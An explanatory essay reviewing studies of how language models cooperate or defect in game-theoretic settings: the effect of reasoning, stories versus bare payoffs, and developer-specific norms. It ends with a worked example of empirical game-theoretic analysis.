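Several studies suggest that models trained to reason at length cooperate less. *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models* (Li and Shirado, 2025) compared models with and without reasoning from four companies. Each model played each single-round game 100 times. In this version of the public goods game, four players put money into a pool, which is doubled and shared equally, so a player gets back half of what it puts in. The table shows how often each model cooperated.

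| Models (without reasoning, then with) | Prisoner's Dilemma | Public goods |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI GPT-4o, o1 | 95, 16 | 96, 20 |
| Google Gemini 2.0 Flash, Flash Thinking | 96, 3 | 100, 2 |
| DeepSeek V3, R1 | 3, 0 | 23, 0 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, without and with extended thinking | 100, 96 | 99, 93 |

Reasoning lowered cooperation in every row, but by very different amounts. Claude hardly changed, and DeepSeek's model rarely cooperated in the first place.

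Li and Shirado also had GPT-4o break its decision into steps. With 15 steps, its cooperation rate in the public goods game fell from 96% to 33%. But GPT-4o wrote the steps itself, and in one published example the last step was to consider uncertainty and "ensure self-interest". Some of the drop may therefore come from the content of the steps rather than from longer thinking.

In groups of four that played ten rounds, average earnings were 3,932 points when all four agents were GPT-4o and 740 when all four were o1. In mixed groups, o1 earned more than GPT-4o by free-riding, but everyone's earnings fell as the number of o1 agents rose. Principals therefore face a social dilemma when they choose a model.

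In *Corrupted by Reasoning*, Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025) had seven agents play a public goods game for 15 rounds. In each round, the agents received 20 tokens and chose between a group whose members could punish and reward one another and a group without punishments or rewards. They then decided how much to contribute to their group's pool, which grew by 60% and was split equally. Each agent ended a round with 52 tokens if everyone contributed everything, and with 40 if nobody contributed. Llama 3.3 contributed 18.7 tokens on average and GPT-4o 13.7, compared with 9.2 for o1-preview and 5.4 for o1-mini.

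The results for o3-mini, which has three levels of reasoning, are less tidy.

| o3-mini's reasoning level | Average contribution | Average payoff per round |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 9.3 | 43.7 |
| Medium | 11.1 | 41.5 |
| High | 12.6 | 37.0 |

Here, agents that reasoned more contributed more but earned less. At the high reasoning level, they earned less than if nobody had contributed. Only punishment can cause this, because a reward gives the receiver exactly what it costs the giver, while a punishment costs the giver 1 token and the receiver 3. The agents wasted the gains from cooperation on enforcing it, so their low payoffs don't simply reflect greater selfishness.

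Other changes in how companies train their models may also explain the apparent effect of reasoning. The newer models that Tewolde and colleagues tested defected in single games even without reasoning, and the researchers speculate that companies now train all their models on text produced by reasoning models. But Tewolde and colleagues told the models to maximise their own points, whereas Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues deliberately gave theirs no goal.

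### Stories and bare payoffs

Real agents will encounter these games within tasks rather than as tables of numbers. *GT-HarmBench* (Cobben, Huang and colleagues, 2026) therefore tests models on 1,535 short stories, which GPT-5.1 wrote from entries in a catalogue of AI risks. Each story has the structure of a simple two-player game. In one, a defence minister must decide whether to accept limits on autonomous weapons while a rival state makes the same choice. Fifteen models each played against a copy of themselves. The table shows how often the two copies reached the outcome with the highest total payoff.

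| Game | Average | Lowest model | Highest model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 47% | 2% | 98% |
| Chicken | 77% | 36% | 92% |
| Battle of the Sexes | 47% | 23% | 68% |
| Stag Hunt | 57% | 20% | 85% |
| Coordination with no conflict | 80% | 50% | 92% |

The average over all the stories was 61%. In the Battle of the Sexes, the copies met slightly less often than if each had tossed a coin. Reasoning alike can hurt them in this game, because if one copy chooses its favourite option, the other will choose its own.

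In the Prisoner's Dilemma, presentation had a large effect. The copies both cooperated in 47% of the stories, but when Cobben and colleagues removed the stories and showed only the payoffs, models chose the equilibrium, which is to defect, about 91% of the time. Adding the payoffs to the stories raised equilibrium play by less, 7.7 percentage points averaged over the Prisoner's Dilemma and Chicken.

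The stories involve wars, elections and patients, and a model may give weight to those outcomes apart from the payoffs in the researchers' table. It would then be playing a different game, in which cooperating could be its best choice. This possibility weakens what otherwise looks like strong evidence that payoffs do not determine what models do.

In another test, the Chicken stories included messages or agreements that led each side to expect the other to swerve. Many models responded to this incentive by driving straight on, and crashes rose from 6% to 26% with messages and to 38% with agreements.

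Payoff tables also leave out most of what happens in a negotiation. *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* (Smith, Abdulhai and colleagues, 2025) describes a 2024 contest that tried to cover more of it. Entrants wrote programs that guided a language model through simulated social situations, such as haggling, a labour dispute and friends choosing a pub. Entrants didn't know which situations or partners the final round would contain. An entrant's agents formed the majority in some groups, but in others a single agent had to fit in with unfamiliar ones.

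Some agents negotiated moderately well but struggled to persuade others or enforce norms. Agents that cannot persuade will find it harder to agree on an equilibrium, and those that do not enforce norms will not carry out the threats that keep a cooperative equilibrium in place.

### Do agents follow their payoffs or their training?

Critics of the game-theoretic approach argue that an agent's training and prompt predict its behaviour better than its payoffs do. The broadest evidence comes from *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026), which tested 25 models from seven developers on 38 games. Cooperation rates ranged from 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for Claude Opus 4.6. A model's developer predicted its cooperation better than its size or reasoning ability did.

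Cooperation also changed between model generations. It fell among OpenAI's small models, from 50.3% for GPT-4o mini to 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano, but rose among Google's Flash models, from 8.3% to 56.8%. Differences in opponents may explain some of the gap between models, but are unlikely to explain all of it. The most advanced models faced only scripted players, usually once per game, while the smaller ones also played one another.

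Joel Leibo of Google DeepMind, who also worked on the Concordia contest, and his colleagues have proposed a norm-based alternative. They suggest that people and language models usually choose an action based on what someone like them does in a similar situation, rather than on which action has the highest payoff. This would explain why stories change behaviour so much. A bare table of payoffs resembles an exam question to which the standard answer is "defect", while a story about arms control brings up other conventions. The proposal also fits *Large language models replicate and predict human cooperation across experiments* (2025), which found that suitably calibrated models can reproduce the overall pattern of human play.

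Evolutionary and complex-systems accounts focus even less on individual reasoning. They describe how behaviours spread through a population, or the combined effect of many simple reactions. They suit cases such as the road experiment, in which agents stayed on a crowded road although any one of them would have gained by switching.

Norm-based accounts, however, predict little until researchers know which norm an agent will apply. It would have been hard to predict, for example, that Google's models would become more cooperative while OpenAI's small models became less so. Researchers can calculate an equilibrium in advance, though it may turn out to be a wrong prediction.

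Defenders of game theory reply that competition will make agents more rational over time. Immorlica and Talgam-Cohen compare an AI agent to the utility maximiser of economics, except that people can program or train its utility. They concede that an agent's response to incentives is less clear than a human worker's and depends on its training. But if developers and users keep the agents that earn more, payoffs will shape that training. When Tewolde and colleagues simulated selection, for example, cooperative models died out when no mechanism protected them.

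Affonso's data on the final round offer the defenders some support. All the models knew that the game had ten rounds. Gemini 3 Pro cooperated 87% of the time in the first round and more than half the time up to the ninth, then never in the tenth. Each player got 3 points if both cooperated and 1 if both defected, and a lone defector got 5. Against tit for tat, always defecting earns 14 points over the game, always cooperating earns 30, and defecting only in the last round earns 32, the maximum. Gemini 2.0 Flash, an older model, mostly defected from the start. Gemini 3 Pro's play is therefore closer to a best response to tit for tat, even though it cooperates more.

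Claude Opus 4.6, by contrast, still cooperated 57% of the time in the last round, where people typically cooperate 10% to 20% of the time. Affonso suggests that training may have made cooperation a goal in itself for this model, but notes that the model may just not be inclined to reason backwards from the end.

Selection will probably work better in some settings than in others. A trading firm measures its agent's profit every day and can replace an agent that loses money. Someone whose agent books appointments may never learn that another agent would have got an earlier slot, and most people choose a language model for reasons unrelated to bargaining. The rational model should therefore fit agents in financial markets sooner than agents on roads or in clinics. Even perfect selection would not determine which equilibrium the agents reach.

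For now, game theory better explains changes in behaviour that depend on what agents stand to gain or what they expect others to do, such as the last-round defections and the crashes in Chicken. Accounts based on training and norms better explain changes that occur when the payoffs stay the same, such as the effects of stories, the developer's identity and the order of the options. In the coordination stories of Cobben and colleagues, shuffling the options lowered the success rate by 10.5 percentage points.

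### Building the payoff table from simulations

Researchers can combine experiments with game theory through empirical game-theoretic analysis, which the computer scientist Michael Wellman helped to develop. They observe how agents behave in experiments, then apply game theory to the choice of which agent to use.

1. Researchers list the strategies they want to compare. These can be trained agents, language models with particular prompts or simple scripts.
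2. They run every combination of strategies many times and record the average payoffs.
3. They treat the resulting table as a new game, in which each principal chooses a strategy from the list, and calculate its equilibria.
4. They look for a strategy that would do better against the equilibrium they found, for instance by training one. If they find one, they add it to the list and repeat the process.

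Suppose two principals each choose one of three types of agent to play ten rounds of the postal swap. A reciprocator plays tit for tat, a last-round defector does the same for nine rounds and then defects, and a constant defector never cooperates. These types roughly resemble Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5 Nano in Affonso's data. The table shows the row agent's total payoff.

| | Against a reciprocator | Against a last-round defector | Against a constant defector |
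|---|---|---|---|
| **Reciprocator** | 30 | 27 | 9 |
| **Last-round defector** | 31 | 28 | 9 |
| **Constant defector** | 13 | 13 | 10 |

Two reciprocators would earn 30 each, but either principal could get 31 by switching to a last-round defector. If both choose last-round defectors, each gets 28 and neither gains by switching. If both choose constant defectors, that is also an equilibrium, but each gets only 10. This equilibrium is easily upset, because in a population of only these two types, last-round defectors do better than constant defectors whenever they make up more than one agent in 16.

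A standard analysis of the ten-round game predicts constant defection. The empirical game instead has a cooperative equilibrium because no agent on the list defects before the last round. If an agent that defects in the last two rounds is added, it earns 29 against a last-round defector, and cooperation until the last round is no longer an equilibrium. Adding agents that defect earlier and earlier eventually brings the prediction back to constant defection. The method therefore predicts well only if the list includes the agents that principals could actually choose, and researchers have to extend the list when better agents appear.

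Tewolde and colleagues carried out a version of the first three steps with their six models but did not search for new strategies. The method also requires testing many more combinations as the number of players grows. If a model can appear more than once, 25 models can form 325 pairs but more than 131 million groups of ten. For a power grid or a stock market with thousands of agents, researchers would have to test a small sample of the combinations and estimate the results for the rest.
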